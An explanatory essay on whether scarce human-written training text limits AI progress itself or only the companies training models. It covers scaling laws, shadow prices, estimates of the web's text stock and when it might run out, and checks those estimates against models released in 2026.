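# Is training data a limit on AI progress, or only on the companies that train models?

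## How language models use training data

Training data is the material an AI model learns from. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn first from a very large amount of text, most of it written by people, and then from smaller collections of worked examples and practice problems. GPT-3, which OpenAI introduced in 2020, learned from about 300 billion units of text, while Llama 3, which Meta released in 2024, learned from about 15 trillion. The amount of text people write is limited, and since 2022 researchers have disagreed about whether the supply of data will hold back further progress. Their disagreement starts from a few quantities and a formula published in 2022.

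### Tokens and parameters

A language model processes text as tokens, which are common words and fragments of rarer ones. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) gives the example "Leiden is beautiful in summer." One standard method splits this into seven tokens: the city's name becomes "Lei" and "den", while the other words and the full stop stay whole. Fragments allow a vocabulary of fixed size to cover words that were not in the model's training data.

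A token corresponds to about 0.8 English words, according to *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2024). The ratio varies with the text and the method of splitting it. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) used a collection of web pages with 16.2 billion words and 22.9 billion tokens, or about 0.7 words per token. At 0.8 words per token, a trillion tokens would fill eight million books of 100,000 words each.

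Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model. They start random, and training changes them in small steps to improve the model's predictions. A model with more parameters can store more facts and patterns, but it needs more computation to process each token. Many recent models reduce this computation with a design called mixture of experts, which uses only some of the parameters for each token. Nvidia's report *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes a model with 550 billion parameters, of which 55 billion are active for each token. The formulas below come from dense models, which use every parameter for every token.

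### Pre-training

Pre-training is the first and largest stage of training. The model receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The training program then adjusts the model's parameters to raise the probability of the token that actually came next, and repeats this across the whole dataset. Because the correct answer is already in the text, nobody has to label the data, and almost any writing can be used. Developers still clean the text they collect by removing menus, boilerplate and duplicate pages, and they give extra weight to sources such as books and Wikipedia.

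Researchers measure error in this stage with the loss, which is the average, over all tokens, of the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct token. A model that always gives the correct token a probability of one in four has a loss of about 1.39, and a model that always gives it a probability of one has a loss of zero. Loss also measures how well a model can compress text, and researchers can use it to forecast how strong a model will be after pre-training (Kaplan, 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*).

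An epoch is one full pass through the training data. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) expresses the total number of training tokens as the number of unique tokens multiplied by the number of epochs. For example, a model trained on one trillion unique tokens for four epochs processes four trillion tokens in total.

### Training compute

The cost of pre-training depends on the size of the model and the length of the text. Researchers count it in floating-point operations, or FLOP, which are single steps of arithmetic. With N for the number of parameters and D for the number of training tokens, the total is roughly

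C ≈ 6ND

Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, according to a count that Kaplan and colleagues set out in 2020. Predicting the token takes about one multiplication and one addition per parameter, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more operations. Training a model with 70 billion parameters on 1.4 trillion tokens therefore takes about 6 × 10^23 FLOP.

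A developer with a fixed compute budget must choose between training a larger model on less text and a smaller model on more. Kaplan and colleagues estimated that a developer with ten times the compute should make the model 5.5 times larger but use only 1.8 times as much text. By that estimate, data was a minor concern, since a hundredfold increase in compute would require only about three and a half times the text. Developers built their models accordingly. GPT-3, DeepMind's Gopher and Megatron-Turing NLG, a model from Microsoft and Nvidia, ranged from 175 to 530 billion parameters, and each was trained on roughly 300 billion tokens.

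### The Chinchilla scaling law

The advice changed when *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud et al., 2022) reported the results of more than 400 training runs at DeepMind. In one set of experiments, the researchers fixed the compute at each of nine levels and varied the size of the model. At every level, loss was lowest at an intermediate size. Models that were too small lacked capacity, and models that were too large used up the compute before they had trained on enough data. The size with the lowest loss gives the compute-optimal split between parameters and training tokens, and both rose in about equal proportion as the compute budget grew.

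The earlier result differed partly because Kaplan and colleagues used the same step-size schedule for training runs of every length. Training takes smaller and smaller steps as it nears its end, so short runs looked worse than they would have with a schedule matched to their length. This made adding text look less useful than making the model larger.

Hoffmann and colleagues summed up their runs in a formula, now known as the Chinchilla scaling law after the model they built to test it:

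L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss at the end of pre-training. E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because nobody can foresee exactly how a sentence will continue. A/N^α is the penalty for having a limited number of parameters, N, and B/D^β is the penalty for training on a limited amount of text, D. The constants A and B set the size of the penalties, and the exponents α and β set how fast they shrink as N and D grow.

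The first published constants were faulty because the program that fitted the formula stopped too early. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed 240 of the runs from a graph in the original paper and found that the published formula implied a best ratio of about 70 tokens per parameter, although Chinchilla had used 20. Their fit gives E = 1.82, A = 482, α = 0.348, B = 2,085 and β = 0.366, and it implies a best ratio of about 20, in line with the other two methods in the 2022 paper. With these constants, doubling the text cuts the data penalty by 22%.

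The test compared Chinchilla with Gopher, using the same amount of compute for each. Chinchilla had a quarter of Gopher's 280 billion parameters and was trained on more than four times as much text. It scored 67.6% on MMLU, a broad set of exam-style questions, against 60.0% for Gopher. Hoffmann and colleagues had also switched to a better procedure for adjusting the parameters, so the new split does not account for the whole gain. The corrected formula still shows that Gopher used its compute inefficiently, because its penalty for limited text was more than two and a half times its penalty for limited size.

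The rule of 20 tokens per parameter can be used to calculate how much text a given compute budget requires. Substituting D = 20N into C ≈ 6ND gives C ≈ 120N². For a budget of 10^26 FLOP, N is the square root of 10^26/120, or about 0.9 trillion parameters, and D is 20 times that, or about 18 trillion tokens. This is a realistic budget for a leading model. The largest known training run, for Grok 4, used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, according to the research institute Epoch AI.

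If training text grows in proportion to a model's number of parameters, compute grows with the square of that number, so text grows with the square root of compute. With a hundred times the compute, a developer would need ten times the text. Epoch AI estimates that the compute used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that pace, a developer who followed this rule would need about 2.2 times as much text each year.

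This is because the formula has two separate penalties, and a larger model reduces only one of them. The table uses the corrected constants for Gopher, Chinchilla and three hypothetical training runs.

| Run | Compute (FLOP) | Parameters | Tokens | Size penalty | Data penalty | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | about 6 × 10^23 | 280 billion | 0.3 trillion | 0.050 | 0.132 | 2.000 |
| Chinchilla | about 6 × 10^23 | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.081 | 0.075 | 1.974 |
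| Balanced run | 10^26 | 0.9 trillion | 18 trillion | 0.033 | 0.029 | 1.880 |
| Larger model, same text | 10^28 | 91 trillion | 18 trillion | 0.007 | 0.029 | 1.853 |
| Balanced run | 10^28 | 9 trillion | 183 trillion | 0.015 | 0.013 | 1.845 |

If the text stays at 18 trillion tokens, the data penalty stays at 0.029 however large the model becomes. That is more than both penalties combined in the balanced run at 10^28 FLOP, so under this law no model limited to 18 trillion tokens could match that run. Small differences matter here, since the gap between Gopher and Chinchilla is only 0.026 in the same units. The bottom three rows extrapolate far beyond the original experiments, which stopped at about 16 billion parameters and 500 billion tokens, so they show how the law behaves but are poor forecasts of any real model.

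Later work has mostly upheld the rule as a rough guide. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, found that the 2022 paper's parameter counts were ambiguous by as much as 15%. They repeated the fit under three readings of those counts, and the best ratio stayed near 20 each time. The ratio is not universal, though. Besiroglu and colleagues cite evidence that a lower ratio is best for higher-quality text, and a rival formula in *Skaling* (2026) predicted one large set of training runs with about half the error of the Chinchilla law. In the Chinchilla law, D counts only fresh tokens that the model sees once each, as *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) makes explicit, and the formula fits badly when developers repeat their data.

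Developers often depart from the compute-optimal ratio on purpose. The ratio minimises loss for a given amount of training compute but does not account for the compute needed to run the model afterwards, which can be far greater for a product with millions of users. A smaller model trained on more text takes less compute to run, and this approach is called overtraining. Meta trained the smallest version of Llama 3, which has 8 billion parameters, on 15 trillion tokens, or nearly 1,900 per parameter. At the compute-optimal ratio, the same compute would have trained a model of about 77 billion parameters on 1.5 trillion tokens, roughly a tenth as much text.

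### Training after pre-training

A pre-trained model can continue a text but does not reliably answer questions or follow instructions, so developers train it further on other kinds of data. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns from requests paired with good responses, written by experts or by a stronger model. In preference tuning, people compare answers, and the model learns to give the sort they prefer. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards needs no example answers. The model attempts a problem many times, a verifier (a program that runs the code or checks the result) marks each attempt right or wrong, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) describes 2,847 problems from past programming competitions, each with a program that evaluates solutions. The developers drew 16 attempts for each problem, so one pass through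 the set yields about 45,000. Other tasks in the same project have the model search company filings and support its answer with evidence from them. The model writes nearly all the text at this stage, while people supply the problems and ways to check the answers.

Training data therefore now includes demonstrations, judgements and problems paired with checkers, as well as web pages. The Chinchilla law does not cover these additions. It predicts pre-training loss, which, as Kaplan points out, does not depend on the reinforcement learning that teaches a model to write code and solve science problems.

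Under the 2022 scaling law, more compute requires more fresh text, but the public supply is finite. Villalobos and colleagues estimate the usable stock at around 300 trillion tokens. Some writers conclude that a shortage of data will slow AI progress. Others argue that it limits only the companies, which have to buy data, secure the right to use it and keep it from competitors. In their view, the technology can still advance because models can learn from less data or generate their own.

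## What it means to say that data is a binding constraint

A constraint is binding if loosening it would improve the result while everything else stays the same. The term comes from optimisation, the mathematics of finding the best choice within given limits, and economists also use it for whatever most holds back a firm or a country. Epoch AI has applied it to forecasting AI progress, asking whether inputs other than computing power "could become binding constraints". The supply of public text is finite, but it is a binding constraint only if having more text would improve the models, and it may bind one company without binding its rivals.

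### Shadow prices

The shadow price of a constraint is the amount by which the best attainable result improves when the limit rises by one unit. Brown University's *Lecture 10* (2022) works through an example that can be read as a small workshop planning its production. The workshop earns 3 on each table and 5 on each cabinet. A table takes one hour on the saw and three hours of assembly, and a cabinet takes two hours on the lathe and two of assembly. The workshop has 4 hours of saw time, 12 of lathe time and 18 of assembly time. The best plan is to make two tables and six cabinets, which earns 36.

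An extra hour on the lathe would raise earnings to 37.5, and an extra hour of assembly would raise them to 37, so the shadow prices are 1.5 and 1. An extra hour on the saw would add nothing, because the best plan uses only two of the four hours available. Saw time therefore has a shadow price of zero and is not a binding constraint, even though the workshop has less of it than of anything else.

Whether text is a binding constraint depends on how much compute a developer has. Suppose a developer has 18 trillion tokens and uses each once. With 10^24 FLOP of compute, the Chinchilla rule of 20 tokens per parameter requires only 1.8 trillion tokens, so the shadow price of text is zero. With 10^28 FLOP, the rule requires 183 trillion, so text is a binding constraint. Under the corrected Chinchilla constants, another 18 trillion tokens would then lower the loss by about 0.005, from 1.853 to 1.848,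 with no increase in compute. Doubling the compute without adding text would lower it by only about 0.0014.

Whether text is a binding constraint also depends on the developer's goal. A developer that overtrains a model of 8 billion parameters could use 10^24 FLOP to train it on about 21 trillion tokens. That developer would run out of text, while a developer seeking the lowest loss with the same amount of compute would have ten times as much text as it needed.

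A shadow price describes the effect of a small change in a limit and can be misleading for a large one. *Convex Optimization* shows that in convex problems, roughly those with diminishing returns, loosening a limit improves the result by at most the shadow price times the size of the change, and tightening it worsens the result by at least that much. In the example with 10^28 FLOP, removing half the text would raise the loss by about 0.007, which exceeds the reduction from doubling the text. Publishers who withdraw text could therefore harm a model more than the same amount of new text would help it.

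Hausmann, Rodrik and Velasco (2005), in *Growth Diagnostics*, recommend that governments first remove the obstacle to economic growth with the highest shadow price, which may not be the most conspicuous one. A country that taxes foreign borrowing heavily, for instance, might gain almost nothing by abolishing the tax if its firms see little worth investing in. Santos and Hani, in *Diagnosing Human Capital as a Binding Constraint to Growth*, give an example from education. Thailand's level of schooling in 2005 had only reached Ghana's level of 2000, yet incomes in Thailand boomed while Ghana's stagnated. They conclude that nobody can tell whether one input is binding without looking at the others. A forecast that text will run out therefore implies slower AI progress only if none of chips, electricity or money runs short first.

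### Missing inputs and expensive inputs

The price of an input is a poor guide to whether it is a binding constraint. The space shuttle Challenger broke up in 1986 after a rubber seal, called an O-ring, failed. A sound seal would have cost almost nothing compared with the shuttle, but no amount of extra fuel could have replaced it. *A Stargate for Data*, by the blogger willdepue, applies the same logic to automating jobs. A dataset that improves a model by 1% can be worth a very high price if it takes the model from doing 99% of a job to doing all of it. The missing data might be a few hundred recordings of how an accounts department settles disputed invoices. These would be cheap to make, but until somebody makes them, their absence is a binding constraint on automating that department.

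In the opposite case, data is expensive, but developers can buy as much as they can pay for. A developer will buy text until the last dollar spent on it improves the model as much as the last dollar spent on chips. It would then turn down more text at the current price, so its binding constraint is its budget. A developer that would accept more text at that price is short of data rather than money. The high price still makes the model worse than it would be if text were free, because money spent on text can't be spent on chips.

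Santos and Hani divide shortages of skilled labour in a way that also applies to data. A country may lack the skills, firms may be unable to reach the people who have them, or hiring those people may be too costly or risky. Similarly, knowledge may never have been written down, an owner may refuse to license the written record, or the licence may cost more than a developer thinks it is worth. Money directly solves only the last problem, though enough of it may persuade an owner to sell, or may pay for someone to write the knowledge down.

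### Slower progress and the scope of a limit

Data is a binding constraint if progress is slower than it would be with more data. This is a much weaker claim than that progress will stop. Progress can even speed up under a binding constraint, so its pace alone doesn't show whether there is one. According to Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), a shortage of high-quality web text made progress in 2025 slower than it would have been with more text, but new techniques such as reinforcement learning kept up the overall pace.

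Forethought, a research group, is mainly concerned with an intelligence explosion, a period in which AI systems take over AI research and speed up their own development. It expects a lack of human data to make each step of that process harder by roughly the same proportion. If successive steps would otherwise take twelve, six and three months, making each 50% longer would stretch them to eighteen, nine and four and a half months, and each would still take half as long as the one before. Progress would keep accelerating only because the proportion stays constant. If the steps instead took 1.5, 3 and 6 times as long, each would last eighteen months and progress would not accelerate at all. Epoch AI reached a similarly limited conclusion when it examined the potential bottlenecks to larger training runs. It found each of them likely to be surmountable, but a company could still lose years or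 billions of dollars in overcoming one.

Limits also differ in scope. Some apply to one method. The Chinchilla law, for example, assumes that a model sees each token once, so a supply that runs out under that assumption may last longer if tokens are reused. Others apply to one company, which may lack an archive that its rival has licensed. A shortage can also affect one country's industry. *China's new AI bottleneck isn't chips* (Stan, 2026) reports that Chinese accounts for just 1.3% of global web content, and the Chinese government has a 2028 plan to build national AI datasets. This shortage is a problem for developers who need a model to be fluent in Chinese, but it does not reduce the supply of English text.

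A data shortage affects the whole industry if no developer can get the data, perhaps because every owner refuses to sell. It limits the technology itself only if no available method could overcome it at a realistic price. A boycott by data owners would not by itself be such a limit, because a new contract or a change in the law could end it without any scientific advance.

### Quantity, quality and coverage

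"More data" can mean several different things. Forethought uses a division that it credits to Herbie Bradley:

- **Quantity** is the amount of data of a kind the developer already has, such as more articles like those on Wikipedia or more coding tasks of the same difficulty.
- **Quality** is how well the data demonstrates a skill that existing data already teaches. Developers can raise it by adding experts' step-by-step solutions to hard mathematics problems, or by filtering out poor text.
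- **Coverage** is the range of knowledge and skills that appear in the data at all. A developer might have thousands of finished financial spreadsheets and no record of how anybody built one.

The Chinchilla law accounts only for the quantity of data, because it treats every token drawn from the same mixture of text as equally useful. A developer could double its stock of web pages without adding anything about how to operate a particular factory machine. A model could learn that skill from a small set of recordings from the factory, with almost no change in its average loss on web text.

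Forethought judges that limits on data quantity and quality are already somewhat reducing the gains from larger pre-training runs. It thinks gaps in coverage could delay the automation of AI research, because there is plenty of data on code but much less that shows good judgement about which experiments to run. Willdepue goes further, calling coverage the binding constraint on automating the whole economy. On this view, today's methods would make models as good at accounting and legal advice as they are at software engineering if developers had comparable data for those fields.

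Models tend to be weakest on subjects that the web covers poorly, which suggests that missing data limits them. But the cause could also be a shortage of ways to check answers. A program can test code automatically, which makes software unusually well suited to reinforcement learning, while a computer can rarely test legal advice. If the main shortage is of ways to check answers, better data coverage would help less.

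### The argument that data limits only the companies

No single source sets out this argument in full. The following reconstruction assembles it from several:

1. Public human text is finite, and the largest models are approaching the limit.
2. Present methods need enormous amounts of text, but learning as such does not.
3. Developers can make or buy further data at a price.
4. The shortage therefore affects companies, through cost, legal access and rivalry, and does not limit the technology.

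The claim about public text rests largely on Villalobos and colleagues, who expect language models to use up the stock between 2026 and 2032 if trends continue. People become competent on a tiny fraction of the text a model reads, which supports the idea that learning needs less text. Gu, in *More learning, less data*, infers that a more efficient combination of algorithm, objective and architecture must exist. The inference is reasonable, but developers cannot yet use the brain's method. Willdepue accepts that much more efficient methods are possible but advises planning without them, because fundamental progress is slow and hard to predict.

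The nearest published statement of the argument is a Time article, *Is AI About to Run Out of Data?* (Ferguson and Levin, 2024). It compares data to oil, drawing on the futurist Ray Kurzweil's idea that both vary greatly in how much they cost to extract and refine. Before the 1973 embargo, oil was cheap and producers tapped only the easiest sources. Higher prices later made it worthwhile to drill deeper and to extract oil from shale. Tidy, labelled datasets that anyone can download are like the easy oil, while badly scanned handwriting, unlabelled video and corporate databases are like the shale. Information that nobody yet records, such as the hand movements of surgeons, lies beyond even these.

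Ferguson and Levin agree with the sceptics that the industry is about to run out of cheap data. They expect companies to pay for the rest as AI becomes more profitable, and they compare synthetic data and more efficient learning to alternative energy. They also expect privacy laws to disadvantage developers in some countries. These points cover most of the reconstruction, but Ferguson and Levin conclude only that a lack of data will not cause an AI bust. They do not claim that it will have no effect on the pace of progress.

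The analogy between data and oil is imperfect because training does not use data up. Burning a barrel of oil destroys it, whereas a thousand developers can train on the same book. Economists call goods that can be shared this way nonrival, and *The Economics of AI Training Data* (2025) treats this as one of the features that a theory of data must capture. Data differs from gold in the same way, although Tamay Besiroglu, who worked on the stock estimate with Villalobos, compared the use of public text to a "literal gold rush" (Fortune, 2024). A developer runs out of data in the sense that it has already used everything once and learns less from each further pass. But its use leaves just as much for other companies, which makes data less scarce than oil or gold.

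The comparison with shale oil is too optimistic in another respect. Refined shale oil can be used like any other oil, but a video of an operation can't replace a legal archive as training data. Ferguson and Levin cite estimates that search engines cannot reach between 96% and 99.8% of online data. Much of that unreachable data is private storage and database records. Their claim that the reserves are orders of magnitude larger than what developers have used is plausible, but the size of the reserves shows little about how much a model would learn from them.

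The economist Tyler Cowen made the same case more briefly in a December 2024 Marginal Revolution post, *Are LLMs running out of data?* He was responding to OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever and other experts who believed that data was running out. "Supply is elastic!" Cowen wrote, adding that more data could perhaps be mobilised for some price. The post is openly tentative, and Cowen defers to the experts on AI itself.

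Economists usually call supply elastic when a 1% rise in price increases the quantity supplied by more than 1%. Cowen gives no figure for data, though the amount developers would have to spend depends heavily on it. Suppose a developer needs 2.2 times as much text each year, as the Chinchilla rule implies at the recent growth of compute, and pays the same price for all of it. If a 1% higher price increases the supply of text by 2%, the price must rise by about half each year, and spending slightly more than triples. If it increases supply by only 0.5%, the price must rise almost fivefold each year, and spending more than tenfold. The first increase would be realistic for several years running, but no company could keep up the second for long, even though more data would be available at a price in both cases.

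Evidence on access and rivalry is easier to find. *The AI revolution is running out of data. What can researchers do?* (Jones, 2025) reports that websites increasingly block the programs that collect training text. *Something changed in how AI gets fed* (Lorica, 2026) describes a web where the information is present but access comes with more conditions. *AI and the Economy* (2026) describes a feedback loop in which a company with more users collects more data, improves its product and attracts more users. It adds that rivals often cannot replicate valuable datasets or buy them in competitive markets. This difficulty supports the claim about rivalry but weakens the claim that developers can buy what they need, because the most valuable data may not be for sale.

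### Whether the distinction holds

One objection to separating companies from the technology is that companies do most of the work at the frontier. If every leading developer has to spend more on data, each has less to spend on chips and researchers, and AI as a whole advances more slowly. willdepue expects AI companies to spend more than $100 billion a year on data by 2030. Besiroglu likewise warned in Fortune that the whole field might struggle to keep up its pace once it had used up human writing. If the objection is right, the shortage slows AI by limiting companies, so calling it a limit on companies gives no reason to think AI will escape it.

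Some data shortages limit one company without limiting the best models. Suppose two developers have equal resources and a publisher sells its archive exclusively to one of them. The other now has a binding constraint, and its next model may be worse, but the best model in the world still benefits from the archive. Similarly, a high price for data may drive a small developer out of the market while a large one can pay, and part of that payment just moves profit from an AI company to a publisher.

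Exclusive contracts can still slow progress at the frontier if they divide the data among rivals. If two developers each have 10^28 FLOP and 18 trillion tokens, with no text in common, both reach a loss of 1.853 under the Chinchilla law. Either could have reached 1.848 with the combined text. Forethought acknowledges this drawback when it proposes that an AI company train a model on a client's records for that client's use alone. This protects the client's advantage over its competitors, but the model learns more slowly than it would from the pooled records of many firms.

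The reply is weakest when every owner refuses, because then no developer has the data. Forethought says the winning sales pitch for business AI today is a promise never to train on the customer's data. It expects owners to give in eventually, because an AI company could offer them more than they would ever earn by keeping the data private, and because firms in a competitive industry would struggle to hold out once a rival had adopted AI. But it says deals might still fail if owners distrust the AI company or hold out for a higher price, or if employees resist training their replacements. If every owner refused, the entire field could slow for years, even though the data and the methods to learn from it already exist.

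## How much human text exists and when it would be used up

The best-known estimate of how much text exists comes from Villalobos and colleagues, who published it in 2022 and revised it heavily in 2024. They estimated the number of tokens on the public web, lowered the figure to exclude low-quality text, and raised it to account for training on the same text more than once. They then projected when the largest training runs would need that much text.

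### The size of the public web

Nobody keeps a full list of web pages, so Villalobos and colleagues used Google's index, the collection of pages its search engine can return, as a stand-in for the public web. They put the index at about 250 billion pages. For the length of a page they turned to Common Crawl, a non-profit archive that supplies most open training datasets. Its average page has about 7,000 bytes of plain text, leaving out the code that controls the layout. A token takes up about four bytes, so a page comes to 1,750 tokens, or some 1,400 words. The whole index then contains

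250 billion pages × 7,000 bytes per page ÷ 4 bytes per token ≈ 440 trillion tokens

The published median is a little higher, at 510 trillion tokens. Villalobos and colleagues repeated the calculation many times, drawing each quantity from a range of values. The ranges are lopsided, which probably explains the higher median. The index could hold anywhere from 100 billion to 1.2 trillion pages, so the top of the range is nearly five times the central figure, while the bottom is two-fifths of it. The 95% interval for the total runs from 130 to 2,100 trillion tokens, and most of that spread comes from the page count.

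Another estimate, made as a check, is based on how much people write. User statistics from the major online platforms suggest that people uploaded between 180 and 500 trillion tokens of text in 2024. Adding up the output over the years, assuming that each internet user writes a constant amount, gives 3,100 trillion tokens. This total includes text that search engines cannot reach, so it is an upper limit for the indexed web.

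| Stock | Median estimate (trillion tokens) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl | 130 | 100–260 |
| Indexed web | 510 | 130–2,100 |
| Whole web, including pages search engines cannot reach | 3,100 | 1,900–5,200 |
| Images | 300 | not estimated |
| Video | 1,350 | not estimated |

In the last two rows, each image or second of video counts as about 30 tokens of text. At that rate, neither the stock of images nor the stock of video is large enough to prevent a shortage.

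### From raw text to effective stock

Much of the text on the web is of little use for training. There is no standard measure of quality, so Villalobos and colleagues looked at how much text other researchers discarded to get the best models. One team filtered out about 30% of the web text from Common Crawl to build a dataset of 5 trillion tokens that outperformed curated collections. Another team cut the raw data to a fifth of its size with ordinary filters, then got the best results by discarding half of what remained. Villalobos and colleagues concluded that developers can use between 10% and 40% of web text, after removing duplicates, without much loss of performance.

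They then allowed for repetition. A model learns something from reading the same text again, and experiments suggested that this could increase a dataset's effective size by a factor of 3 to 15. The upper end would require far more passes over the data than developers normally make, so they capped the factor at 5.

The middle of each range gives 510 trillion × 0.2 × 4, or about 400 trillion tokens. That is close to the paper's token count for when the stock is fully used. Epoch AI's summary of the paper gives an effective stock of around 300 trillion, with a 90% interval from 100 to 1,000 trillion. The cut for quality and the allowance for repetition almost cancel out, so the result can be mistaken for a count of distinct text. A developer that used all 300 trillion would train on about 75 trillion distinct tokens four times each.

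The allowance for repetition may be too high for current models. According to *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity* (2026), mixture-of-experts (sparse) models overfit more to repeated text than dense models do, meaning they learn more of its details at the expense of patterns that carry over to new text. If such a model gained only half as much from repetition, its effective stock of text would be half as large.

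### When demand would reach the stock

Villalobos and colleagues projected demand for text in two ways and weighted them equally. First, they fitted a trend to about 80 language models published between 2010 and 2024, whose datasets grew about 2.4-fold a year. Second, they projected the compute available for the largest training run and used the Chinchilla rule to find how much text that run would need. The two projections agree until about 2030, when the compute-based one begins to flatten.

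The largest datasets in 2024 had about 10 trillion tokens. If they grew 2.4-fold each year, they would reach 24 trillion in 2025, 58 trillion in 2026, 138 trillion in 2027 and 332 trillion in 2028, so the median date for using up the stock is 2028. The 80% interval is 2026 to 2032. Overtraining would bring the date forward, to 2027 if developers used five times the compute-optimal ratio of tokens to parameters. A training run that used the full stock under the Chinchilla rule would take about 5 × 10^28 FLOP and produce a model with about 20 trillion parameters.

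The estimate of the stock could be wrong by a factor of ten and still support a forecast spanning six years. Demand grows 2.4-fold a year, so a tenfold error would move the date by only about two years and eight months. The growth of the web matters even less. Villalobos and colleagues put it at between 0 and 10% a year. If it were 20% for a whole decade instead of 10%, the final stock would be about 2.4 times larger, equal to one year's growth in demand.

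Progress could continue after the text runs out, because developers could still enlarge their models. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that doing so would improve models as much as a further hundredfold increase in compute with a matching increase in text, after which the gains would level off. They expected synthetic data, other kinds of data and more efficient learning to overcome the shortage, partly because developers would invest more in those methods as text became scarce.

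### Why the 2022 forecast was wrong

In 2022 the same team had forecast that developers would use up high-quality text by 2024. They assumed that good training data had to be a roughly even mix of web text and curated sources such as books and scientific papers, so the small supply of curated text limited their estimate of the total to about 10 trillion tokens.

Later research undermined that assumption. Carefully filtered web text was found to train better models than curated collections, which raised the estimate of high-quality text fivefold. Experiments also showed that developers could repeat data several times with little harm, which multiplied the effective stock by another two to five. Together these changes made the estimated stock 10 to 25 times larger. At the forecast rate of growth, the larger stock would last between 2 years 8 months and 3 years 8 months longer, which accounts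 for most of the shift in the projected run-out date from 2024 to 2028.

Demand, by contrast, grew about as fast as the old forecast had predicted. Meta trained Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens in 2024, more than the total stock of high-quality text in the 2022 estimate. The forecast underestimated supply because it did not anticipate that researchers would learn to use more of the text that already existed.

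So the effective stock depends on filtering and training methods as well as on the number of words on the web, and any date for its exhaustion relies on an unstated prediction about those methods. The revision raised the estimated stock at least tenfold, which gives some support to people who expect the shortage to recede as techniques improve. But both sources of that increase are limited, because the usable share of the web cannot keep growing and each extra pass through the same text teaches a model less.

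### The forecast against the models of 2026

The forecast window opened in 2026, so the newest models are a first test of the forecast. Few developers publish the size of their datasets, but DeepSeek, a Chinese company that releases its models' weights, does. It trained its V4-Pro model on 33 trillion tokens and the smaller V4-Flash on 32 trillion, according to The Decoder's *As agentic AI pushes rivals to raise prices and cap usage*. Each figure is about a tenth of the effective stock and a little over half of the 58 trillion tokens that the 2.4-fold trend gives for 2026.

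Datasets have also grown more slowly than the forecast assumed. DeepSeek's previous version, V3, came out at the end of 2024 and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, according to Kili Technology, a company that sells training data. V4-Pro was trained on 33 trillion, so DeepSeek's datasets have grown less than twofold a year. From Llama 3 to V4-Pro, dataset size grew about 2.2-fold in two years, or roughly 1.5-fold a year. If the largest datasets grew 2.4-fold a year from V4-Pro's level, they would reach 300 trillion tokens in late 2028. At 1.5-fold a year, they would reach it in 2031. Both dates fall within the original interval, though two or three models are a weak basis for a trend.

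Slow growth could mean either that developers don't need more text, which would count against calling text a binding constraint, or that they can't find more text worth using. DeepSeek also added scientific papers, technical reports and records of AI agents at work to V4's dataset, and filtered out mass-produced web pages, so 33 trillion likely overstates how much public human text the model was trained on.

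The two V4 models show that performance depends on more than the amount of training text. Both were trained on almost the same amount, but *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that V4-Pro did significantly better on tests of knowledge, and attributes this to its larger number of parameters. According to DeepSeek's model card, V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters, of which 49 billion are active for each token, while V4-Flash has 284 billion, of which 13 billion are active.

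Measured by training compute, the limit looks further away. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, said in December 2026 that most Claude models released that year took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, including some that advanced the frontier. This is less than one five-hundredth of the 5 × 10^28 FLOP at which text would run out under the forecast. Anthropic had expected to be using more compute by then. In March 2025 it said that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10^26 FLOP model but that future models would be much bigger, according to a note published by Willison (2025).

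In *backslashN's Shortform*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong (backslashN, 2026), Vladimir Nesov points out that the word "most" in the statement means Anthropic's largest models, Fable and Mythos, could have used more. The forecast was for the largest training run in the world, and Grok 4 had already reached about 5 × 10^26 FLOP in 2025, a hundredth of the compute in the forecast. If compute kept growing fivefold a year from there, it would reach 5 × 10^28 FLOP in 2028, as predicted.

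More importantly, the forecast converted compute into text with the Chinchilla rule, which is for dense models. A sparse model can use far more text for its compute than that rule predicts. DeepSeek trained V4-Pro on 33 trillion tokens. Counting only the model's 49 billion active parameters, that took 6 × 49 billion × 33 trillion, or about 10^25 FLOP. For that much compute, the rule gives less than 6 trillion tokens, and DeepSeek used nearly six times as many. V4-Pro thus used one five-thousandth of the compute in the forecast but about a twelfth of the 400 trillion tokens that go with it.

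A training run with compute C uses √(rC/6) tokens, where r is the number of tokens per active parameter. The table shows the result for several values of r. The middle two values are Nesov's guesses at the best r for a model that uses an eighth of its parameters for each token.

| Tokens per active parameter | Text used by a run of 10^26 FLOP | Compute at which a run would need 400 trillion tokens |
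|---|---|---|
| 20 (Chinchilla rule) | 18 trillion | 5 × 10^28 FLOP |
| 60 (Nesov's lower guess) | 32 trillion | 1.6 × 10^28 FLOP |
| 120 (Nesov's higher guess) | 45 trillion | 8 × 10^27 FLOP |
| 670 (V4-Pro) | 106 trillion | 1.4 × 10^27 FLOP |

Nesov's guesses imply that most of the 2026 Claude models were trained on at most 32 to 45 trillion tokens, which is in line with DeepSeek's count. backslashN notes that Anthropic's total includes reinforcement learning, so the true figures are probably lower. A developer that combined V4-Pro's ratio with Grok 4's compute would need about 240 trillion tokens, which is most of the effective stock. Text could therefore run out at much less compute than 5 × 10^28 FLOP, and Kaplan's statement alone is not enough to conclude that the limit is still far away.

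Nesov also guesses that a larger pre-training run, which Anthropic has postponed until January 2027, will use about 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP. At 60 tokens per active parameter, the run would need about 120 trillion tokens. That is within the effective stock, but more than the roughly 100 trillion distinct tokens of good text on the indexed web. If these guesses are right, a leading developer might have to repeat data or find text elsewhere as early as 2027.

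### Claims that the text has already run out

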